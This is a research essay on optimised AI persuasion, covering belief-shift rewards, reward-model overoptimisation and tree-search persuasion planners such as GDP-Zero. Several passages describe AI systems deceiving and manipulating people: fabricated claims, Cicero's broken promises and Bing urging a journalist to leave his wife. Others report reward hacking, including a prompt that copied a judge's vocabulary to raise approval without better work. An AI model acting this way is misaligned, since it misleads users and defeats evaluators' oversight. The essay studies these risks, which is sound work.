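In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane misleads you with true statements about recent crashes. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the methods that carry an intermediate risk of harm. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion when a speaker selects facts. The courtroom example suggests a way to distinguish them. The judge knows how the prosecutor chose his evidence and adjusts her belief accordingly,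 whereas the story about crashes works only if the traveller forgets the uneventful flights. Selection looks more manipulative the more it relies on the listener failing to adjust for it. This may be why a one-sided speech is acceptable from a defence lawyer but not from someone posing as a neutral adviser.

Suppose a doctor urges a patient to accept a treatment that would help him, and tells him the most moving true story she knows, about a man who refused it and died. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can be part of good reasoning. Carroll and colleagues think that graphic warnings about smoking aren't clearly manipulative, even though they tell smokers nothing new. Whether the doctor's story gives the patient a fair idea of the odds matters more than whether the treatment benefits him, because manipulation can harm his autonomy even if it improves his health. The story may help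 him grasp a real danger if a third of those who refuse the treatment die, but it will probably mislead him if only one in ten thousand does.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) analyses a speaker who, like the doctor, wants to inform and to persuade. If the speaker can't commit in advance to a rule for choosing which anecdotes to share, even a small desire to persuade can make communication much less accurate. A program that searched thousands of true patient stories for the most moving one would make this worse, because it would choose the story for its emotional effect rather than for how typical it was.

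A scoring program can mislead people without anyone intending it. In the earlier best-of-12 example, the gym's system sent the member the false claim about back pain 72% of the time. The message is manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, since it misrepresents the facts in a way likely to distort her decision. It is strategic deception by Jones and Bergen's definition if a scorer that rewarded accuracy would have led the system to send the plain reply instead. Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent arguably applies too, because the system compared replies by their predicted effect. But the stricter definition of deception requires a sender who believes the claim is false, and neither the language model nor the scoring network needs to represent whether the claim is true.

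A promise that was sincere when made can also count as deceptive under one definition and not another. Suppose a player in a negotiation game promises not to attack an ally, means it, and then finds a better move next turn. El-Sayed and colleagues count a promised reward as deceptive if it never arrives. By that standard, a friend who offers to help you move house has deceived you if his van breaks down that morning. Requiring intent to deceive avoids this result, but it excuses too many broken promises by a program that makes a new plan every turn, as Cicero's illustrate. Each promise can match the program's current plan and still be unreliable if the objective gives no weight to keeping it. A better test for such a program is whether it could have predicted, when it made the promise, that it would probably break it.

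### What a belief-shift reward measures

*Belief shift* is the change in a listener's stated belief or attitude between the start and the end of a conversation. It makes a convenient reward because a program can calculate it without judging the arguments. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training language models as prosecutors, using records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A second model plays the juror, and the reward is

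r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · r_f

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in the defendant's guilt, μ₃ is the belief after three rounds, and r_f is a score for reasoning and stating claims in the correct format. If the juror's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.8, that adds 0.3 to the reward, whether the prosecutor quoted a real witness, played on the juror's fear of crime or invented a confession. The reward contains no information about fabricated claims, so the researchers had to count them separately.

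*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a reward after every turn, equal to half the change in the listener's belief:

r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

The designers reward the change in belief because rewarding its level would credit the persuader for a listener who already agreed. Summed over a conversation of T turns, the rewards come to (B_T − B₀)/2 because the intermediate beliefs cancel. Each turn's reward shows whether that turn moved the listener, but not whether it did so with evidence or a trick. The designers combine this reward with end-of-conversation rewards for the goal and for strategy.

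A framework based on Bayesian persuasion has the same weakness if the reward leaves out the honesty requirement. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) describe their subject as influence through selective disclosure, without deception. Their reward is the value to the persuader of the listener's final choice, minus the value expected beforehand, with no penalty for a false message. The simulated listener also receives only the message and the basic facts of the situation, not the persuader's rule for choosing what to write.

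Belief shift can still be useful in an experiment where researchers already know the method of influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) used it to test whether a warning interface reduced the effect of a chatbot built to pursue a hidden objective. In ordinary use, the same shift could come from a good argument. A penalty for false claims would discourage the invented confession but not the true stories about plane crashes.

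Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a judge shows that a reward for shifting beliefs has little to do with informing people. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge's belief rises by 0.2 in 60% of cases and falls by 0.3 in the other 40%, so the average shift is zero. The average is also zero for any other investigation he reports honestly, even one that reveals the whole truth, as long as she understands it and her starting belief matches the real share of guilty defendants. If a persuader's average reward stays positive, at least one of these conditions must have failed. Listeners may have started out too sceptical, in which case the persuader could be correcting them, or they may be failing to allow for selected evidence or believing false claims. The researchers chose the Old Bailey jurors' starting beliefs of 0.5 or 0.1, so some of the upward shift could be a correction, which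 the formula rewards as much as an equal shift produced by a lie.

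## The argument that search makes fluent text more persuasive

The argument that optimisation makes a language model's text more persuasive and less honest comes in pieces from several people. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Many goals depend on what other people believe or do.
2. Feedback on whether a message worked is cheap and plentiful.
3. Search and training find messages that imitation would rarely produce.
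4. Planning over several turns achieves what no single message can.
5. Listeners adapt more slowly than the system that is trying to influence them.
6. The objective doesn't penalise illegitimate means.

The conclusion is that stronger optimisation brings more influence and less honesty. Only the last premise concerns honesty, so a system could become more influential without becoming less honest.

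In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in a widely read post that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Altman gave no reasons there and didn't mention search. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post from the GPT-3 era, gives many of the reasons to expect this, along with some of the best objections.

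### Goals that depend on other people

In 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that language models may pick up human goals by imitating human writing, because people choose their words to sell a product, win an election or get someone to marry them. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* suggests that a model learns such goals as "modes", much as it learns separate languages, and that something in a conversation can switch one on. Russell's example is the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which wrote pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. The same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

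The modes Russell describes come from imitation alone, as does the purposeful-looking driving in the Mountain Car example. In a hybrid system, the designer supplies the goal, and many designers have a commercial reason to choose one that involves persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* puts spending on digital advertising at roughly $400 billion in 2020.

One difficulty is that the beliefs that are easiest to change may matter least. The post distinguishes beliefs that guide people's actions from beliefs they profess to show which group they belong to. A gym member might tell the assistant she is convinced, then cancel the next morning. But a designer can reward the action instead of the opinion, as the gym does by counting only members who still pay.

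The argument assumes that changing people's minds helps a system reach its goal. This assumption is strong when the goal is sales, donations or votes. It is much weaker for a program that fixes software, where changing someone's mind helps only if the reward depends on the user saying that the bug is gone. The argument would have broader support if a system began trying to change people's beliefs even though its objective didn't include them. If systems with such objectives reached their goals just as often without trying to change beliefs, the argument would apply only to systems built to persuade.

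### The price of feedback

The forum post makes a rough estimate that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, and the listener could report an opinion after each one. The author thinks this task suits machine learning well because it is short and the reward arrives immediately.

The author also admits that this reward is poor. It measures an opinion minutes after the conversation, and people don't always say what they believe. Lasting changes in behaviour take longer to observe and have many causes besides the conversation. The gym, for example, must wait a month for each result, and some members will leave because they move house.

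Suppose a new message raises the share of members who stay from 80% to 81%. To detect that difference despite this noise, the gym would need to send the new message to about 25,000 members and the old one to another 25,000, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). A single gym couldn't run that experiment, but a chat company with hundreds of millions of users could run it many times. A reward model can also pool results from different messages, so no message needs its own trial.

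Researchers could test whether opinions stated right after a chat are a good enough training signal by training one persuader on those opinions and another on behaviour several weeks later. If both changed later behaviour equally, the immediate opinions would be good enough. If the first changed only what people said at the end of the chat, the 30 million conversations would be much less useful than they seem.

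### What search might find

In Go, training a network to win made it much stronger than training it to imitate experts. The argument assumes that a similar improvement is possible in conversation. Search can find messages that the original model rarely writes. If the model writes a particular appeal once in 1,000 replies, 1,000 drafts have a 63% chance of including it at least once. Training can then make the model use that appeal routinely.

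A rare message still might not be much more persuasive than a common one, because persuasion may have a ceiling not far above what skilled people already achieve. The forum post argues that our ancestors presumably gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so few easy tricks should remain. As further support, it cites the small effects of canvassing and a finding that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Humans did not evolve under comparable pressure to play Go well, which may be why a program could go so far beyond human play.

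The post replies that it is possible to be at least as persuasive as the most charismatic people are when they have plenty of time with someone and know a lot about them. Political campaigns can't buy that much personal attention. A companion program that talked to someone every evening might influence them about as much as an opinionated and fairly charismatic spouse does.

This is a good reply to the claim that persuasion has a low ceiling, but it is an argument about time and familiarity, not search. A language model with no persuasive objective could also talk to someone every evening. To isolate the effect of search, an experiment would have to give two versions of one model the same facts and the same amount of time, and use search to optimise only one of them. The premise that search adds persuasive power would fail if careful instructions made the ordinary version equally persuasive.

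The post gives rough estimates, which it calls "very made-up numbers", for technology that arrives at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning. It puts a 15% chance on an AI that about half of people would come to trust above other sources, even after a warning that it might lie. It gives 30% each to companions and assistants with a more moderate influence.

### Planning several turns ahead

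A planner can accept a worse result now for a better one later. The gym's assistant might use its first message to ask why the member joined, which does nothing yet to keep her, and then use her answer in its third message to persuade her to stay. Russell describes a slower version on social media, citing theoretical work and simulations that suggest a recommender system trained to maximise clicks can learn to change its users over time so that their choices become more predictable. He adds that outside researchers can't run large experiments to check this on real platforms because the companies don't give them access.

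A persuader has no exact simulator like AlphaZero's, so errors in its guesses about the listener accumulate. If a simulated listener gives the right kind of answer 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of simulated conversations will still match the real one after five answers, so most of the search beyond that point explores conversations that won't happen.

A planner can search again after every real answer, though, so it only has to rank its next few options correctly, not predict the whole conversation. If asking about the member's reasons works better than offering a discount for most of her likely answers, a crude simulation may be enough to show it. Experiments are needed to measure how closely simulated listeners match real ones.

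Another objection is that planning may be unnecessary. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that a system only has to gain enough trust that the person comes back for advice before the effect of the last conversation wears off, rather than persuade them permanently in one conversation. A system could do this by making each short conversation go well, without planning beyond it. Persuasive AI would then be easier to build, and the comparison with AlphaZero would be less relevant.

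A direct test would compare a program that looks several turns ahead with one that picks the best next message, using the same language model and scoring model for both. If looking ahead changed real people's decisions more often, that would support the claim that planning adds to persuasion. A gain against simulated listeners alone would not be enough, since the planner could be exploiting flaws in the simulation.

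### Whether listeners keep up

A company can retrain its assistant and change what every user hears overnight, while each user has to notice a new trick herself or hear about it from someone else. This difference in speed is the main reason to think that the optimiser will keep finding tricks faster than users learn to resist them.

But a listener can defeat a trick she doesn't understand by closing the window. Tadepalli argues that AI does much better in experiments than in public life because people in experiments have already agreed to pay attention. He reports on an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters targeted.

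Some of his other evidence is weaker. Republican campaigns accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But many things affect an election, and an AI-generated advertisement isn't necessarily optimised for persuasion. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. That report dates from 2024, so it provides little evidence about newer models.

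The texting figures are harder to dismiss, but they concern strangers who wrote to people uninvited. Someone who already uses an assistant every day has no reason to end the conversation. In the forum post's hypothetical scenario, the assistant is reliable on everything its user can check, such as local news or how to write a letter, so she also trusts it on questions she can't check. She would become wary only slowly, because most of her experience with the assistant would be good.

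The premise that listeners adapt too slowly to keep up with the system is more plausible for assistants and companions than for advertisements and unsolicited texts. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same people for months while the operator kept retraining the system. If the system's influence faded despite the retraining, listeners would be adapting fast enough. The results would have to include people who stopped using the system, because averaging only over those who stayed would make it look more persuasive than it was.

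### What the objective leaves out

Russell compares a badly specified objective to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas got his wish, and his food turned to gold too. The forum post predicts a similar result from ordinary customer feedback, even if nobody sets out to build a persuader. Users tend to reward answers they like, so the assistant learns to tell them what they want to hear.

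Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy formalize this idea in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes, such as rewarding an assistant for each member who stays, and *deontological* if it scores the actions themselves, such as training a language model to imitate people. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective tends to produce catastrophic outcomes. To prevent this through the objective alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

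The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment thoroughly, and no persuader knows its listeners that well. The paper also finds that the right limit on the agent's abilities makes outcomes valuable as well as safe. The theorem is therefore a reason for concern about very capable systems, but it doesn't imply that the gym's assistant will lie.

A planning system might not lie if honest argument works best. Its search for persuasive messages would then find accurate, relevant ones, and nobody would need to penalise inaccurate or irrelevant ones. Honesty is also more effective when the relationship lasts. A gym member who discovers that the gym's assistant invented a cancellation fee may leave and tell her friends, so a gym that rewards its assistant for keeping members for five years would discourage that lie more than one that counts only the next month.

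The reply is that honest messages are a subset of all messages, so the highest-scoring message overall must score at least as high as the highest-scoring honest one. Even if honesty is best on average, a dishonest message can score higher in a particular conversation, and the search treats each conversation separately. A longer time horizon discourages only lies that people discover. The member may find out about a fake fee, but she will probably never learn that the assistant exaggerated how many people her age injure themselves without a trainer.

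The sixth premise describes a common design choice, but designers can choose differently by adding a penalty for false claims. However, the penalty needs a way to detect false claims, and the search can exploit the detector's mistakes as it can exploit mistakes in any other score. Researchers could test whether honesty works best by counting unsupported claims per message as optimisation gets stronger, with the topic and available facts unchanged. A flat or falling count would be good evidence that it does.

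### The overoptimisation curve

The main technical objection to the argument is overoptimisation, where pushing the score higher eventually makes the real outcome worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its judgements as the true quality of a reply. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those judgements from pairs of replies. A language model generated many drafts, a small reward model selected one, and the large reward model scored that draft.

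As the number of drafts grew, true quality rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in true quality over the original language model, and d is the square root of the divergence from that model. The number α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly errors in the small reward model reduce the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and falls back to zero at d = α/β.

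For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. The divergence for k drafts is about ln k − (k−1)/k, as before.

| Drafts k | Divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Twelve drafts bring most of the benefit in this example. Going from 150 drafts to 60,000 takes 400 times as much computation and loses a third of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then used it to predict the result for 60,000.

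Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), with its own values of α and β. It moved the model much further from the original than best-of-k did for a similar improvement, so a given d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. A penalty on divergence worked like stopping the training early, because quality still depended only on how far the model had moved. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

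Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations for the shape, and the first is noise. Suppose the scoring model's errors are random and vary as much as the real differences between replies. Replies that score two points above the mean are then only one point better on average, because half of their apparent lead is luck. This kind of noise makes the real gain smaller than the gain in score, but it can't make true quality fall.

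The second explanation accounts for the fall. A reward model is trained on ordinary replies, but a strong search finds replies unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may usually have been better in that data, so the model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after they have become tedious. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which suggests that they scored unfamiliar replies more accurately.

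### What later studies add

The judge in Gao and colleagues' experiment was itself a model, but the same rise and fall appears where the true answer is known. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that with best-of-k on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy improved with more drafts and then declined. It proposes subtracting points from answers that look unfamiliar to the scoring model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't avoid the problem.

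A decline isn't certain, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-k to an auction whose winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The paper calls the rise and fall inevitable, but its theorem allows four outcomes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or decline from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a scoring model that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. The errors do damage only if they favour the replies that the search is likely to choose.

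More feedback raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scoring model and K is the permitted divergence. They tested the dependence on M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model as the judge, and found a close fit. The formula also puts a value on the forum post's $100 million. If each of the 30 million conversations counted as one comparison, they would amount to a hundred times the largest data set in the study. By the bare formula, the achievable gain would rise by only about 17%. This is a long extrapolation, and in the tests with the smallest scoring model a plain logarithm, which would give 37%, fitted almost as well. Either way, cheap feedback soon stops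 bringing large improvements unless the language model that writes the drafts also gets better.

Studies disagree about how much a better writing model helps. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found that the larger one started from a higher level, gained less from optimisation and overoptimised by about the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used language models as judges, found that peak results were higher with larger writing models and with larger judges. It covers only 16 combinations of sizes and settings, and its researchers don't claim a universal law.

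### Failed persuasion and dishonest text

Overoptimisation limits real persuasion. If the gym's engineers use too much search, the assistant will send messages that get high scores from the scoring model but don't persuade members. This is fairly good news for someone worried about superhuman persuasion, because adding computing power doesn't increase influence indefinitely.

Messages beyond the peak may also be worse in other ways. Suppose the scoring model learned from old conversations in which members often stayed after the assistant mentioned a health benefit. A mild search might produce messages that mention one, while a stronger search produces messages that promise to cure back pain, diabetes and insomnia. Members might not believe these promises and leave, so the assistant would be both less persuasive and less honest.

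Wahi reports a case in which optimisation raised an evaluator's approval rate without improving the work. A system that looked for defects also had to explain its findings, and an AI judge checked the explanations. A revised prompt raised the judge's approval rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

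The judge there was a machine, but people can make the same kind of mistake. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without necessarily grasping it. Their experiment couldn't detect such a failure, because it treated the judge's verdict as the truth. They also caution that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curve may not hold for models that are.

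An operator who measures real outcomes can stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the number of drafts using examples that have both a score and a true result. The operator can also retrain the scoring model on fresh feedback as the assistant changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, dividing the same total movement into k rounds of retraining adds βd ln k to the final quality, as long as α and β stay the same. Going from one round to ten would therefore add as much quality as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also notes that each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

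These corrections improve whatever the operator counts as the true result. If the gym counts members who stay, retraining will remove the absurd promise about diabetes, because real members don't believe it, but will keep a modest exaggeration that they do believe. The curve doesn't measure honesty, so an assistant at its peak can still mislead half the people it keeps. An experiment on optimised persuasion therefore has to track the scoring model's rating, what real listeners later do, and how many of the claims are true as the optimisation gets stronger.

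## Tree search over possible replies in a conversation

Several teams have run tree search on persuasive conversations, which gives some evidence on whether looking ahead makes a language model more persuasive. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) describes GDP-Zero, the closest counterpart to AlphaZero's search. Its task is to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children, and comes from PersuasionForGood, a dataset of conversations in which one person asks another to donate.

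### How GDP-Zero chooses a reply

Before each reply, GDP-Zero chooses among seven *dialogue acts*, short descriptions of what a message does, rather than searching over every possible wording. The acts are appealing to logic, appealing to emotion, citing the charity's record, asking what the listener knows about the charity, asking for a donation, greeting the listener, and doing something else. The team left out some acts that human persuaders had used, such as telling a personal story, because they didn't suit a chatbot.

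One language model, ChatGPT in the main tests, fills every role in the search. As the policy, it picks the next act 15 times, and the program converts the counts into probabilities. As the speaker, it writes a message that carries out a given act, and as the *simulated listener*, it writes the other person's reply. The program then adds a direct request for a donation to the simulated conversation, and the model answers ten times as the listener. An agreement to donate scores 1, a positive reaction 0.5, a neutral one 0, a negative one −0.5 and a refusal −1. The average of the ten scores is the value estimate.

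None of this involves training, so ChatGPT is the same after GDP-Zero's search as before it.

The search repeats AlphaZero's four steps, and at each point it selects the act with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c · √ΣN / (1 + N)

Q and N are the average value and the visit count, as in AlphaZero, and c is 1. The formula in the paper leaves out AlphaZero's prior, so the bonus depends only on the visit counts. The backup step doesn't flip signs either, because the tree contains only the persuader's acts and the simulated listener isn't an opponent.

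Suppose the search has tried three acts nine times in total, so that the square root is 3.

| Dialogue act | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to emotion | 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Appeal to logic | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Ask a question | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The next simulation tries the question, which has the lowest average but also the fewest visits. If it returns a value of 0.20, the question's average falls to 0.33 and its score to 1.12. The increase in total visits to ten raises the score of the appeal to logic slightly, to 1.39, so the search tries that next.

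When the simulations end, GDP-Zero picks the act it visited most. By then it has usually written more than one message for that act, and it sends the one that led to the highest simulated value. This last step is a best-of-k selection, with k set to three in most of the tests.

### Rewriting the conversation on every pass

A person can respond to an appeal to emotion in many ways, whereas a move in Go has only one result. Earlier dialogue planners mostly used *closed-loop search*, which stores one simulated answer at each point in the tree and builds the rest of the branch on it. If a real person would be unlikely to give that answer, the whole branch is based on a conversation that is unlikely to happen.

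GDP-Zero uses *open-loop search* instead. Each point in its tree is defined only by a sequence of acts, such as a question followed by an appeal to logic. The program writes new messages and answers each time it passes through a point, so an act's value is an average over several versions of the conversation. To save time, it keeps up to k versions at each point and then reuses those at random.

If one simulated answer in five is badly wrong, a closed-loop search has a 20% chance of building a whole branch on a bad answer. With three versions, the chance that all three are bad is 0.2³, or 0.8%, but only if their errors are independent. If ChatGPT simulates every listener as more generous than real people are, all three versions will contain the same error, and averaging won't remove it.

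Open-loop search also has the drawback of grouping different replies together. After a request for a donation, one simulated listener may agree and another refuse, but the tree has a single node for both. The search therefore gives each possible next act one rating across both listeners, although one needs thanks and the other needs reassurance. GDP-Zero partly avoids this problem by searching again after every real reply.

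Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether each reply was more persuasive than the one a human persuader had written at the same point in the conversation. Plain ChatGPT won 87.2% of these comparisons, closed-loop search 88.1% and GDP-Zero 91.1%. With Codex, an OpenAI model that was much weaker at this task, the figures were 38.1%, 39.2% and 45.5%. Closed-loop search added only about one percentage point with either model.

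### What the 2023 tests found

In the main automated test, GDP-Zero and plain ChatGPT each wrote the next reply at 154 points in 20 existing conversations, and ChatGPT then judged which reply was more persuasive.

| Simulations per reply | Time per reply | Preferred to plain ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds | 50.65% |
| 10 | 36 seconds | 50.86% |
| 20 | 75 seconds | 53.24% |
| 50 | 740 seconds | 59.32% |

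With 154 comparisons, a result has a standard error of about four percentage points. The first three rows are therefore consistent with chance, but the last probably isn't. The starting value of each act's average also mattered. When the team set it to 0.25 instead of 0, GDP-Zero reached 57.79% with only ten simulations.

Using ChatGPT as the judge is a bigger problem than the sample. ChatGPT also wrote the replies, simulated the listeners and estimated the values, so the search may have found replies that ChatGPT rates highly. When both replies were identical, ChatGPT chose the first one 95.45% of the time, so the team had to shuffle the order. It also tended to prefer longer replies.

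Yu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with people recruited on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Some talked to GDP-Zero, some to plain ChatGPT, and some to RAP, a system that chooses the act using rules from human experts and then has ChatGPT write the message. GDP-Zero ran ten simulations per reply, which took about 35 seconds. The team kept 40 survey results for GDP-Zero, 35 for ChatGPT and 36 for RAP.

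| Average answer | RAP | ChatGPT | GDP-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of donating (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot increased my intention to donate (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 |
| Chatbot was convincing (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| Chatbot was manipulative (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.96 | 2.29 |

The comparison with plain ChatGPT isolates the effect of search quite well. ChatGPT also chose an act and then wrote a message from the same instructions, so the two systems had the same fluency and knowledge.

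The groups were too small to measure a modest effect. The difference in the probability of donating is 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.23. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 600 people per system. The figure is also based on what people reported about themselves after the chat, not on money given. Of the 216 people who took part, 74 didn't reach or complete the survey. If impatient people were more likely to abandon GDP-Zero because it was slow, those who stayed to rate it may have been unusually cooperative.

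The paper marks GDP-Zero's ratings for being convincing and for not being manipulative as significant at the 1% level. An ordinary t-test comparing GDP-Zero with ChatGPT, based on the published averages and standard deviations, gives weaker results, with p-values of about 0.08 and 0.04 respectively.

GDP-Zero's lower rating for manipulation is the opposite of what the argument for worrying about search predicts. This may be because GDP-Zero asked for a donation less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often later, and balanced emotional appeals with logical ones, while ChatGPT relied on emotional ones. People may have found the early requests pushy. But the rating measures only the manipulation that people noticed. Also, none of the acts GDP-Zero could choose from was dishonest, and the team didn't count false claims in the messages.

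The human test provides little evidence about planning several turns ahead. Under the published formula, the first simulation evaluates the current conversation, and the next seven will usually try each of the seven acts once. A search of ten simulations therefore has about two left to look further ahead. It mostly compares possible next messages, which a much simpler program could also do.

### Planners before and after GDP-Zero

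Before ChatGPT was released, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, tested tree search for persuasion on British people's views about university tuition fees. Their chatbot used prewritten arguments, and users picked their counterarguments from a menu. Before each turn, the program ran 1,000 simulations to find the arguments most likely to change the user's belief and address the user's concerns, such as jobs or fairness. It predicted both from surveys of other people and the user's answers to a short questionnaire. A baseline chatbot chose at random among the arguments that answered the user's last point.

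Both chatbots used the same written arguments, so fluency can't explain any difference between them. On a slider from −3 to 3, belief moved by an average of 0.162 among the 126 people who talked to the planner and 0.139 among the 119 who talked to the baseline. The planner moved slightly more people in the intended direction (51.6% against 48.7%), but also more in the wrong direction (41.3% against 37.0%). The change in belief was statistically significant only for the planner, but this doesn't show that the planner was better, which would require a test of the difference between the two chatbots. Hadoux and colleagues call the results modest.

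Studies of later planners report much larger gains, nearly all in simulation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, replaced the tree with *nested rollouts*. Their planner, NRPA-GD, simulates whole conversations of up to ten turns and gives each act a weight that determines how often the planner tries it. A successful conversation scores 1, minus 0.001 per turn. The planner then raises the weights of the acts in the best conversation so far and lowers the rest. For example, with four equally likely acts and a step size of 1, one update raises the chosen act's probability from 25% to about 48%. A level 1 search runs up to ten conversations, and a level 2 search runs up to ten level 1 searches, each starting from the weights improved by the earlier ones.

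With ChatGPT again as the judge, replies from level 1 beat those from plain ChatGPT 68.61% of the time and took 239 seconds each. Level 2 replies won 77.49% of the time and took 1,039 seconds each. Replies from GDP-Zero, which the team reran with a newer model, won 58.66% of the time and took 636 seconds each.

Wang and colleagues also tested NRPA-GD as a buyer haggling over second-hand goods. The score covered whether it reached a deal and how quickly, but not the price. With ChatGPT, moving from level 1 to level 2 shortened the average negotiation from 3.11 turns to 2.61, but the buyer got a worse price. The price moved 52% of the way from the seller's target to the buyer's, down from 64%. DPDP, an earlier planner in the same comparison, shows a similar trade-off. Its tree search closed 97% of deals, compared with 74% for its trained policy alone, but moved the price only 27% of the way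 to the buyer's target instead of 41%. NRPA-GD's prices hardly changed when it used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Still, the pattern is a simple example of how more search can improve the score while worsening something the score leaves out.

The same group then gave its planner a description of each listener's personality and way of making decisions. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new planner persuaded 75% of simulated listeners to donate with five iterations, 97.5% with twenty and all of them with a level 2 search. The planner practised on a simulated listener with the same description as the one it then had to persuade, whereas a real fundraiser would have to guess that description.

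The group's comparison table also puts GDP-Zero's success rate at 32.8%, below the 46.8% for a language model with standard instructions. This reverses the ranking from 2023. A model told to reason about its goal before replying reached 54.3% without tree search. These figures come from different models and experiments, and the definition of success varies. *UP-NRPA* gave its simulated listeners strategies for resisting persuasion, such as doubting the charity. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), which uses the same charity task, describes dropping such instructions because they made the listeners biased and repetitive. A planner's success rate can therefore depend as much on how researchers set up the listener as on the planner.

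In the human evaluations in both Wang papers, three annotators compared 50 conversations or replies for each task, but nobody was trying to persuade the annotators themselves.

### A planner in live conversations

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner in live conversations. Participants played residents in the path of a wildfire, and a chatbot acting as an emergency operator tried to get them to leave. The planner doesn't use tree search. It learned from earlier conversations which of several operators' styles was most likely to succeed after a given answer from the resident, and it picks a style before every message. This is like AlphaZero's network playing without search, since any foresight comes from the learned value estimates.

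DiPS had a success rate of 79%, averaged over nine characters, compared with 74% for the same language model without a planner. Across all conversations, DiPS persuaded 44 of 54 residents, and the model without a planner persuaded 42.

In simulation the ranking was reversed, with 63% for DiPS and 81% for the plain model. After the researchers revised both the simulated residents and DiPS's instructions, DiPS scored higher, 92% to 88%. The revised simulation doesn't independently confirm the human result, because the researchers used that result to make the revisions.

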